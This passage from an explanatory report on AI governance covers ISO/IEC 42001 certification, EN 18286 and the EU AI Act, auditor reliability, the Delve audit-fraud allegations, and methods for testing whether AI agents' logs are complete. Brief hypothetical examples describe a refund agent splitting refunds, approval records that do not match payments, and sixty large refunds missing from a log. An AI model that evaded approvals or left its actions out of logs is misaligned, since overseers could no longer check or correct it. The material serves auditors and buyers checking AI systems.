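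ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. In January 2024 the law firm DLA Piper (2024) still expected it to become a harmonised standard. By May, officials were explaining why it did not fit the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) notes that the standard's objectives and terms differ from the Act's, that it focuses on the organisation with little attention to the product, and that its technical coverage has gaps. The Commission's questions and answers add that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

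For example, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and can concern the company's own profits. A company could remove this mismatch itself, because a note to clause 6.1.1 allows it to use a safety-based definition.

The focus on the organisation is harder to overcome. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. The Act leaves the numbers to the provider, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it makes the test a legal duty. It also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could not defend a dangerous system by showing that it was profitable.

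The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which was called prEN 18286 in draft. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the project's approval to October 2024 and the start of the consultation on the draft to October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act.

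CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), dated 18 March 2026, is the European edition of the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001. The letters "EN" mean only that the European bodies have adopted a standard. Suppliers can't use them as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), broadly shows what a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would still have to do, although the final text may differ in places. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act. A table matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and most have a counterpart, including those on documents, competence and management responsibility. Part of the text on nonconformities is taken word for word from clause 10.2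 of ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, so a company would have to build most of those from scratch.

Complying with EN 18286 does not show that an AI system is accurate or safe either. The draft covers the risk-management part of Article 17 only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Separate standards cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data quality, and these were still drafts in October 2025.

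Tarnholt's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Tarnholt would not need EN 18286. That would change if it built a tool to rank job applicants, even for its own use, because the draft counts a company that puts its own AI system into service as a provider. Tarnholt could then reuse its document control, training records and procedure for correcting failures. It would still have to test the ranking tool, and its limit of 2,000 euros a month would not help it decide how many good applicants the tool may wrongly reject.

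## How an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is earned, kept and read

Once Tarnholt has written its policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and has followed them long enough to have records, it can hire a certification body to audit its management system. The first audit has two stages. The certificate then lasts three years, as long as Tarnholt passes a shorter audit each year.

### Who checks the certification body

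Certification bodies must follow two standards themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all management systems, including those for quality and the environment. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists the requirements of both. A certification body seeking accreditation has to show which of its procedures meets each requirement.

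Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors need a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems. A year of AI work probably prepares an auditor to follow how Tarnholt monitors its agent, but not to find a flaw in how a developer trains its models. The team can bring in a technical expert to advise, but the expert may not act as an auditor. A team leader needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits count instead, so some leaders may be new to AI audits.

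Accreditation bodies such as ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch RvA accredit a certification body for one standard at a time. DQS, for example, already certified companies for information security when ANAB accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026 (DQS, 2026). ANAB's requirements for this accreditation include ISO/IEC 42006. In March, BSI announced that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from all three bodies (BSI, 2026). Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), so a certificate issued under ANAB's accreditation should also count in Britain.

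An accreditation body may send someone to watch an audit, but it does not audit Tarnholt again. A firm without accreditation can also issue a document headed "ISO/IEC 42001", possibly without anyone having checked whether its auditors meet any of these requirements.

### Application and scope

In its application, Tarnholt states the scope it wants, its sites, its outsourced processes and the name of any consultant who helped build the management system. The certification body can decline the work, for example if it has nobody who understands language models.

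Tarnholt proposes the scope, but the certification body must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Tarnholt could limit the certificate to its management of the refund agent and leave out the AI that recommends products, but it should then have to include the payment software and the people who approve refunds. The developer of the rented model stays outside the scope, but Tarnholt's risk assessment must cover its dependence on that developer.

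Before the audit, the certification body must also ask whether Tarnholt will withhold any confidential records. If the team cannot do an adequate audit without them, the audit cannot go ahead until Tarnholt grants access.

### How many days the audit takes

Certification bodies calculate audit time in auditor days, so two auditors who spend two days at Tarnholt use four. The method is in an annex to ISO/IEC 42006 that ISO leaves out of its free sample, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table of days that the firm attributes to the standard. The number of days depends on the organisation's role and on how many people, including contractors, do work that affects the AI management system. Part-time work counts in proportion.

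Tarnholt has 300 staff, but few of them work on AI.

| Group | People | Share of time | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who maintain the agent | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Staff who approve refunds | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Legal, security, finance and management | 8 | 25% | 2 |
| Contractor who tests the agent | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Total | 34 | | 13.5 |

For 11 to 15 people, Sensiba's table gives 4 auditor days for an AI user, developer or provider, 6 for a producer and 8 for a client with several roles. The estimate for Tarnholt is therefore 4 days if it counts only as a user, but 8 if it also runs the agent for other shops, because that makes it a provider as well. Sensiba's definition of a producer includes companies responsible for designing, testing and deploying services that use AI, which could already describe Tarnholt. The certification body should therefore settle the role before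 it quotes a price.

An auditor might spend one of the 4 days on stage 1 and three on stage 2. That leaves three eight-hour days to cover seven clauses and up to 38 controls, or about half an hour on average for each clause or control. In that time an auditor can read a procedure, interview the person responsible and look at a few records, but can't check many of the agent's 12,000 monthly refunds.

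The table doesn't include the number of refunds. If Tarnholt dismissed its 20 approvers and let the agent pay every refund itself, its headcount would fall to 7.5 and the estimate to 3.5 days, even though the agent would be more dangerous. The table is only a starting point, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires the certification body to consider complexity, outsourcing and the risks of the client's activities. A good certification body would add time in this case. It must record its reasons for the length of the audit, and a buyer can ask Tarnholt for the number of days and the reasons.

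### Stage 1 and stage 2

In Stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes this stage at the certification body Schellman, where Tamura leads such audits. Over one or two days, the auditors read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability, and meet the people responsible. They then report "areas of concern", which could become nonconformities if the company doesn't address them. At Tarnholt, the auditors might notice that the statement of applicability excludes event logs while the treatment plan relies on them.

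Companies usually have 4 to 12 weeks to deal with such problems before stage 2. Tamura writes that the auditors may have to repeat stage 1 if more than six months pass.

In stage 2, which Tamura says takes from three to more than nine days, the auditors look at what the company does in practice. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to confirm that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people at work and examine samples of records. At Tarnholt, an auditor would probably ask to see several months of results from the monthly refund comparison and ask what the head of payments did about the worst one. The auditors must also look at Tarnholt's internal audit and management review.

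The audit must consider whether the management system enables Tarnholt to meet its legal duties, but a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB's checklist includes. An auditor could accept Tarnholt's process for tracking consumer law without checking whether any particular refusal of a refund was lawful.

### Nonconformities and the decision

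An auditor who finds a nonconformity must link it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. All others are minor, but several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can count together as a major one.

If two of the 20 approvers have no training record, that is probably a minor nonconformity. Suppose also that Tarnholt stopped its monthly comparison of refunds in February, and nobody noticed until the auditor asked for the results in June. Most auditors would probably call that major, since Tarnholt had no way of knowing whether its most important control still worked. The grading takes judgement, and Tarnholt can dispute it. If Tarnholt and the auditors cannot agree, the audit team leader must record the disagreement and refer it to the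 certification body.

Tarnholt must then analyse the cause and propose a remedy. The auditor may not suggest either, because that would be consulting. For the major nonconformity, Tarnholt might compare the missing months' refunds and set up an alert for any month without a comparison. The certification body must verify that this has worked before it grants a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

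For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept Tarnholt's plan. Tarnholt could therefore receive its certificate before the two approvers have had any training. The certificate does not have to list unresolved nonconformities, so a buyer who wants to know about them should ask for the audit report.

Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant certification. This gives the certification body a chance to catch weak work by its audit team, though the decision-maker relies largely on the team's report.

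### Keeping the certificate

If the certification body grants Tarnholt's certificate on 1 October 2027, the first surveillance audit must take place by 1 October 2028 and the second during 2029. The recertification audit must be complete before the certificate expires on 1 October 2030.

Every surveillance audit covers internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and progress towards the company's objectives, but it need not cover the whole system. Tamura writes that the initial audit includes every Annex A control in scope, while auditors often check only a sample in surveillance audits. She puts the length of a surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit's, which for Tarnholt would be 1.3 days, or 2.7 if it has several roles. But she also gives a usual range of two to more than five days, so a small company should not count on a one-day audit.

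Tarnholt might replace its rented model a month after one of these visits and not see an auditor for another eleven months. It has to tell the certification body without delay about major changes to its management system and processes, but it is debatable whether a new model counts as a major change if the procedures around it stay the same.

The recertification audit again covers the whole management system. If Tarnholt has not corrected a major nonconformity by the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months of expiry if Tarnholt completes the outstanding work. After six months, Tarnholt needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

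A certification body must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the yearly audits. The certificate is then temporarily invalid, and if the company doesn't solve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws it or reduces its scope. Customers can start this process by complaining. If the bank discovers that Tarnholt's agent has been splitting refunds for months, it can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether Tarnholt's management system is working. The certification body can also audit Tarnholt at short notice.

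AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, an auditor "recertified" Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, about a year after its first certification in March 2025 and found no nonconformities. An audit after one year is usually a surveillance audit, so "recertified" may not mean that the auditor examined everything again. Customers can check this in the audit report, which Microsoft makes available to them.

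### How many certificates exist

There appears to be no reliable public total for 2026 of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or of the bodies accredited to issue them. The best-known count of certificates is the yearly ISO Survey. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces its figures for 16 standards, which do not include ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, the survey counted 96,709 certificates to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard.

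Schellman, BSI, DQS and Aprio have all announced accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, so there were at least four accredited bodies by 2026, and probably many more. BSI, which sells certification, also published a survey reporting that 26 per cent of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard. Taking steps can mean anything from buying a copy to preparing for the stage 2 audit, so the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations hold a certificate.

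### Reading a certificate

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells office automation software, contains most of the information a buyer needs.

| Item | Automation Anywhere's certificate | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A-LIGN | Does the issuer confirm that the certificate is still valid? |
| Accreditation mark | The small print mentions a mark but no accreditation body by name | Whose logo is on the page, and does that body accredit the issuer for ISO/IEC 42001? |
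| Scope | AI-based automation products, hosted in cloud environments that the company manages | Does it include the product on offer, in the form the buyer will use? |
| Roles | AI provider and AI user | Do they match what the company does? |
| Sites | Headquarters in San Jose | Do the people who build and run the product work there? |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Which controls did that version exclude, and has the company changed it since? |
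| Dates | Issued 21 October 2025, expires 21 October 2028 | Has the company passed its yearly audits? |

The scope needs the closest reading. Automation Anywhere's begins with "all AI based automation software products", but a later line limits it to products hosted in cloud environments that the company manages. Software that a customer runs on its own servers is probably not covered. The scope also includes "custom homegrown models", although the certificate does not list the role of AI producer. There may be a good reason for this, but a buyer who cares about those models should ask how the auditors examined their development.

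A genuine certificate may not cover the system a buyer cares about. If Tarnholt's scope read "the AI management system supporting product search and recommendations", the bank would learn nothing from it about refunds. A certificate can also be suspended before its expiry date, and a PDF of it on the supplier's website would look the same. Buyers can check with the issuer, or search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* for companies that Schellman has certified. For its own certificate, Google directs customers to IAF CertSearch, an international database.

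When AWS announced its certification in November 2024, the scope covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. SageMaker, its service for building and training models, was not included. A company can extend its scope, so the current certificate is the one to check. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, and AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages that service, not how the other developers trained their models. AWS warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". If Tarnholt rented its model through Bedrock, it would still need its own audit to be certified.

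A company can hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the management system behind some of its AI products and not others. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, while Microsoft announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot separately. Google writes that its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", but only the management system behind them can be certified. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not imply that the certificate covers a product, and A-LIGN prints a warning to that effect on Automation Anywhere's certificate. ServiceNow states more carefully that its certification "is limited to" the management system supporting its AI, and gives its roles and the version of its statement of applicability.

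Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ANAB's accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for auditors, was not published in its final form until six months later. Neither the announcement nor Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's scope. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and refers users of its consumer products to another page. This suggests that the scope centres on business customers but does not confirm it. A buyer can request the certificate through Anthropic's Trust Center to check whether the scope includes model training and the consumer apps, and whether Anthropic is listed as a producer as well as a provider.

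**OpenAI.** The wording in OpenAI's *Security & privacy* is much broader. It describes a management system that covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as both producer and provider. On its face, this includes ChatGPT for private users and the development of the models. The page lists the standard under "Our accreditations", although accreditation is for certification bodies. It also shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge, but gives no issuer, site, expiry date or version of the statement of applicability. A buyer would have to ask OpenAI for the certificate to find these details.

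## Choosing an auditor who can be relied on

A certificate is worthless if the auditor never did the work, even if the issuer is accredited, the scope is suitable and the date is valid. Tarnholt has to judge an auditor before it signs a contract, while the bank has to do so afterwards, often with only the report to go on.

### What to check

Competence depends on the people who carry out the audit, so Tarnholt should ask who they are and what they have audited before. It could also ask how they would check whether the agent pays customers too much. An auditor who understands the problem will propose matching refunds with orders rather than reading the refund policy.

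The firm also needs enough staff. If three examiners sign 600 reports a year between them, each has about one working day per report. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) advises companies to check a firm's size, capacity and references, and to ask how it chooses samples and stays independent.

An auditor's most important financial tie may be to somebody other than the client. Suppose a software vendor refers 200 customers a year to the auditor. Tarnholt's fee matters little by comparison, and an auditor who keeps finding fault with the vendor's customers could lose all those referrals. Tarnholt should ask who recommended the auditor, whether anyone earns a commission, and how much of the auditor's income comes from that person or company's referrals. If the auditor's fee depends on the result of the audit, Tarnholt should look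 elsewhere.

Consulting creates a different conflict, because an auditor that designed Tarnholt's approval screen would later have to judge its own work. Certification bodies may not advise the companies they certify, but a buyer should also check whether a sister company of the certification body has advised them. The Journal of Accountancy treats heavy promotion of bundled services as a warning sign.

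It also matters who can punish the auditor for bad work. An American firm needs a licence from a state board of accountancy to issue a SOC 2 report, and the board can suspend it. SOC2Auditors, a commercial directory, explains that AICPA membership is voluntary and does not authorise a firm to issue these reports. Firms that do SOC 2 work also undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine their work and grade the firm pass, pass with deficiency or fail.

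A firm that advertises its enrolment in peer review may not have a grade yet, because the first review is ordinarily due 18 months after enrolment (Pearlman, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, written for the risk-software vendor Lema). The bank should therefore ask for the latest review report. If the auditor is an accredited certification body, the bank can check with the accreditation body. A specialist AI testing firm may be accountable only to its clients and the courts. It may still be the best choice for testing an AI agent by attacking it, but the bank would have to examine its methods more closely.

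### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. It advertised results in days instead of months. The start-up investor Y Combinator backed it, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts its valuation at $300 million.

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred Delve customers that the company had left a spreadsheet open to the public. The spreadsheet contained links to draft audit reports, which the email called fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for one of those customers published a detailed accusation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleges that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and had willing audit firms sign them.

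DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files, and 493 of them contain the same clumsy sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" in the section where each company is supposed to describe its own system. The repetition proves little, since small software companies often use similar security tools and the same templates.

The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, 259 of the drafts were Type II reports, and all of them stated that certain controls could not be tested because the company had had no security incidents, had lost no customers and had seen no significant change of key staff. Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of keeping every customer during the months its report covered, the chance that all 259 did so would be only about 7 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be roughly one in 700 billion.

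Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the company had filled in the blanks for its description, network diagram and signature. One has an auditor's report on a company called "g", apparently because somebody was testing the software that produced the drafts. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports, including those of the companies Ziina and Cluely, and says the text had not changed. This matters because a conclusion in a draft would do no harm if the auditor later tested the controls and rewrote it.

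DeepDelver alleges that two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO/IEC 27001, handled over 99 per cent of Delve's customers in the preceding six months. It calls them Indian "certification mills" with little more than postal addresses in the United States. An Indian office isn't evidence of a bad audit. The serious allegation is that the firms signed reports without examining anything. The leaked text alone can't prove that, because an auditor might have done real tests and then left the template unchanged, which would still be poor work.

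Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the main accusations. The company's chief executive, Kaushik, denied them again at more length in early April, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. The table separates what Delve disputes from what it accepts.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | What Delve accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Delve wrote them before any testing | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve provides draft reports before the auditors test |
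| Similar wording | Delve generated the reports from one template | Standard controls and auditors' own templates naturally lead to similar text | It uses templates |
| Evidence | Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened | The documents were starting points for customers to edit | It supplied pre-filled minutes, policies and forms |
| Audit firms | They signed whatever Delve gave them | They were independent and accredited | It has since removed firms that fell short of its standards, without naming them |
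| Leak | Delve exposed the files itself | An attacker posed as a customer and took the data | The spreadsheet was its own |

Kaushik's complaint about "cherry-picked screenshots" is fair for parts of the article, but not for a count of all 494 reports, which others can repeat because DeepDelver published the files. Delve's replies also don't explain why drafts contained test results for companies that had not yet described their systems. In a December email reproduced by DeepDelver, Kaushik attributed the exposure to "human error", but by April he was describing a cyberattack. Both could be true if someone found the open spreadsheet and copied it. An attacker's motives would not change what the drafts contained, but they are a reason to be careful with claims supported only by DeepDelver's word, such as its account of private conversations.

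Delve apologised to customers for falling "short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks), and stopped its automation from interacting with auditors' work. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Y Combinator had removed Delve, which one of Delve's founders described as "parting ways". The AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

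Delve's customers had shown the reports to their own customers, which was a worse problem than having to find new software. Companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). DeepDelver admits that its own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and said nothing when they led to false answers in buyers' questionnaires. The company then lost several deals when buyers asked for more proof.

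Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* goes further and blames a data breach at Mercor, a supplier of data to AI developers, on a "fraudulent compliance startup", apparently Delve. It describes a class action, filed on 1 April 2026, that accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. But the article treats the allegations against the start-up as fact, and even a proper audit might not have prevented the breach.

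The AICPA announced it was looking into allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It said it would act against any members who had broken professional standards, worked without a licence or failed to enrol in peer review, and that it refers unlicensed firms to state boards where appropriate. The AICPA can investigate its own members and those of certain state societies, but it cannot prosecute anyone or award damages. Accreditation bodies could act over the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, but only against firms they had accredited.

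As of early December 2026, no court, regulator, professional body or accreditation body appears to have published a finding against Delve or its audit firms, so the accusation of fraud remains unproven.

### Signs of a worthless report

The leaked files concerned information security, but an auditor could just as easily use a template to write a report on an AI system. Tarnholt's bank can look for several signs without seeing the auditor's files.

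The dates may show that the conclusion was written before testing. If a report covers January to June, the auditor cannot have finished testing in May. The bank should ask when the tests took place, who did them and when Tarnholt first saw a draft with results in it. Standard wording in the opinion is normal, because professional standards largely determine it, but it is not normal for the results to be written in advance.

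A buyer who holds reports on two suppliers from the same auditor can compare the test sections to spot copied text. With only one report, the buyer can look for details specific to the supplier. A report on Tarnholt's agent should mention refunds, the 200-euro limit and the people who approve larger payments. If most of the tests consist of asking staff whether a control works, the auditor has largely relied on Tarnholt's own claims.

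A buyer can most easily recognise an implausible price by working out the hourly rate. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went on the penetration test, the rate would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. A low price can have an innocent explanation, since software that collects records directly from a client's systems saves auditors time. But it saves much less of the time they need to decide what could go wrong at that particular client.

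### Changing who chooses and pays

Tarnholt's auditor risks losing next year's fee if it reports eleven unapproved refunds. The bank, which would suffer from a lenient report, pays the auditor nothing. Reputation should correct this if buyers reject reports from careless auditors, because clients would then avoid those firms. But DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at its report. If buyers only check that a report exists, a company has little reason to pay for a good one.

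One remedy is for companies to pay a fixed contribution into a pool, which then pays the auditors. Tarnholt could then no longer threaten to withhold the fee. However, whoever runs the pool might buy the cheapest audits, and companies could leave a voluntary pool as soon as it produced unwelcome results. A pool therefore probably has to be required by law, or backed by a group of large buyers who accept only reports paid for through it.

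An insurer could pay for the audit instead. If it covers Tarnholt's losses from wrong refunds, it loses money when an auditor misses them, so it has a good reason to hire a careful one. But that reason applies only to losses it insures. A customer with weak English who never gets her 60 euros back may never make a claim, so the insurer would have no financial reason to look for people like her. It might also keep the findings to itself.

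If a regulator or a random draw assigned auditors, companies could not shop for a lenient one. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and subject to repeat checks. Few AI auditors understand every kind of system, however, so a random draw might send a specialist in hiring software to examine an AI agent that handles refunds. Limiting the draw to firms with proven experience of the relevant kind of system would reduce this problem, but there might be very few of them.

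Rotation requires a company to change auditors after some years. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before its fraud came to light, and a new auditor would at least have had less reason to defend old conclusions. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works and may miss more in the first year, and the company still chooses who it is. DeepDelver alleges that Delve switched to another audit firm for ISO/IEC 27001 after the leak. If so, the new firm was no more independent than the old one.

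A single buyer can get part of the benefit without waiting for any of these schemes. The bank could give Tarnholt a list of three acceptable auditors, agree on the criteria with the one Tarnholt picks, and have the auditor send the report directly to the bank. Tarnholt would still pay, but the auditor would have more to lose by displeasing the bank than by displeasing Tarnholt. Small buyers rarely have enough influence to insist on this.

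### Policing the auditors

A regulator, the PCAOB, inspects the auditors of American listed companies. For SOC 2 auditors, the main check is peer review. Its great advantage is that reviewers can open the working papers, which a buyer never sees. But its usual method was poorly suited to catching copied reports, because a reviewer who reads one file can't tell that the next is identical.

In May 2026, the AICPA changed its guidance for peer reviewers. If deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now select several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, samples and tests (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). If these are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its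 quality management or pay an outsider to review completed engagements. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early and help them choose which engagements to examine.

Comparing five reports should be enough to expose a firm that copies everything. It is less likely to catch a firm that changes the wording but still tests nothing, unless the reviewer also traces some of the evidence back to the client. Reviewers also come from the profession they review, so they may hesitate to put a colleague out of business.

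The AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would give peer review an even larger role. Complaints about auditing work would go to the firm's current or next peer review instead of the AICPA's ethics division. The AICPA expects this to correct faults sooner and use its resources better. That seems plausible for an honest firm that makes mistakes, but a firm accused of signing reports without testing needs an investigation, and its next review might not happen for some time.

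According to the summary in Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, the ethics rules also require auditors to decline or stop work if a deal with a software vendor restricts their control over scope, timing or evidence and no safeguard is sufficient. Auditors who get most of their clients through the vendor have the strongest reason to overlook such a restriction.

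A published register would let buyers check a firm's licence, past sanctions and review results in one place, and California lawmakers have taken up the idea for AI auditors. The register should also name the people who run each firm, because they could otherwise close one company and open another with a clean record. Buyers might mistake a listing for a mark of quality, as they do with enrolment in peer review. Strict entry rules could also exclude small research groups that are better at testing AI than a large accounting firm. The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center", whose badge would be more informative than a plain listing if the AICPA withheld it from weak firms.

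Liability would make auditors pay for losses caused by false assurance. If the bank lost 100,000 euros because an auditor certified tests that never took place, it could recover the money from the auditor. This gives auditors a direct reason to do the work, and the people who suffered the loss would enforce the rule. But the bank would have to prove that a proper audit would have prevented the loss, and a firm with no assets could not pay anyway. Honest auditors might charge more and write vaguer conclusions, or refuse AI work. A narrower rule seems better: full liability for tests the auditor invented or knew to be false, limited liability for honest mistakes, and compulsory insurance so that there is money to collect.

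### The British roadmap

Britain's government treated the problem as one of building a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, promised immediate support for outside firms that check AI systems. It counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

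The forecast depends on wider use of AI, and having more auditors would not make them more reliable. The SOC 2 market also grew quickly, which attracted the vendors and high-volume audit firms that the AICPA is now trying to control. The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the plans in it may no longer be current policy.

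## Testing whether logs are complete and unaltered

Whichever auditor Tarnholt hires will rely heavily on logs, which are software's records of what it did and when. To test whether people approve large refunds, an auditor would normally pick refunds from the agent's log and look for an approval for each one. If 60 refunds never reached the log, the auditor cannot pick them, and the approval rule may appear to work perfectly. The auditor therefore has to test the log before relying on it.

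The auditor should also watch Tarnholt's staff export the log, or export it personally, because a file looks complete even after someone has filtered out a few hundred rows.

### Six properties and how to test them

| Property | Test at Tarnholt | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: every refund has an entry | Match payments to log entries, and log entries to payments | A payment without an entry |
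| Accuracy: the entries are true | Compare the amount, customer and order number with the payment and order records | The log shows 60 euros, but the bank paid 160 |
| Protection from change | List every account that can write, alter or delete entries, and recompute the stored hashes (explained below) | The engineers who maintain the agent can delete its entries |
| Reliable time stamps | Make a test refund at a known time and compare the clocks of all the systems involved | An approval appears to come after the payment |
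| Retention | Ask for entries from the oldest day that Tarnholt should still hold | The policy promises a year of entries, but the log starts in March |
| Enough detail to reconstruct a decision | Have somebody explain one refund from the records alone | An entry names an approver but no amount |

To find out who can change the log, the auditor should get the list of accounts directly from the storage system, ask why each account needs its access rights, and try to delete an entry from a test copy. If any of the five engineers who maintain the agent can edit its log, the log is weak evidence about their mistakes.

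Small clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the log records a refund at 14:03:08 and the approval screen shows the approval at 14:03:10. Either the agent paid before anyone approved, or the two clocks differ by at least two seconds. The auditor cannot tell which without knowing how far apart the clocks are.

To reconstruct a refund, an auditor needs records of the model version, the system prompt in use that day, the customer's messages, and any human approval. The auditor also needs a record of each tool the agent called, the values it passed to the tool, and the data it got back. Rerunning the model can't replace these records, because it may give a different answer.

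Auditors need to check approval records with particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that requires a person to approve every email its agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues permissions had none for that email. The click showed only that somebody had used the account. At Tarnholt, "approved by clerk 7" is similarly weak evidence unless the record also identifies the refund and the amount, since the agent could have changed the amount after the clerk clicked.

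### Sixty missing refunds

In April, Tarnholt's payment system shows 12,000 refunds and the agent's log shows 11,940. The difference is 60, or 0.5 per cent.

The auditor first checks that both systems cover the same refunds. The payment system might include refunds that clerks made by hand, or the two systems might use different time zones. The auditor then matches individual refunds by refund number, because equal and opposite errors cancel out in a total. Suppose 11,925 refunds match, leaving 75 payments without a log entry and 15 log entries without a payment.

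The 15 entries are refunds that the agent logged just before midnight on 30 April and the payment system paid on 1 May. Another 15 refunds, logged on 31 March and paid on 1 April, account for part of the 75 payments. The remaining 60 have no log entry on any day.

The auditor sorts those 60 by time, amount, customer, software version and approver. If all of them fall within three hours on one afternoon, when the log server was down, and their amounts are similar to the rest, the outage is the likely explanation. Tarnholt should have noticed it and recovered the records, but there is little reason to suspect that anyone hid anything.

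Suppose instead that all 60 missing refunds exceed 200 euros. If 2,400 of April's refunds are that large, a random failure would have dropped only about 12 of them, so something about large refunds is keeping them out of the log. The missing entries are still 0.5 per cent of all refunds, but they are 2.5 per cent of the refunds to which the approval rule applies. The auditor should find out who started each missing refund, what the order was worth and who could have removed the entry.

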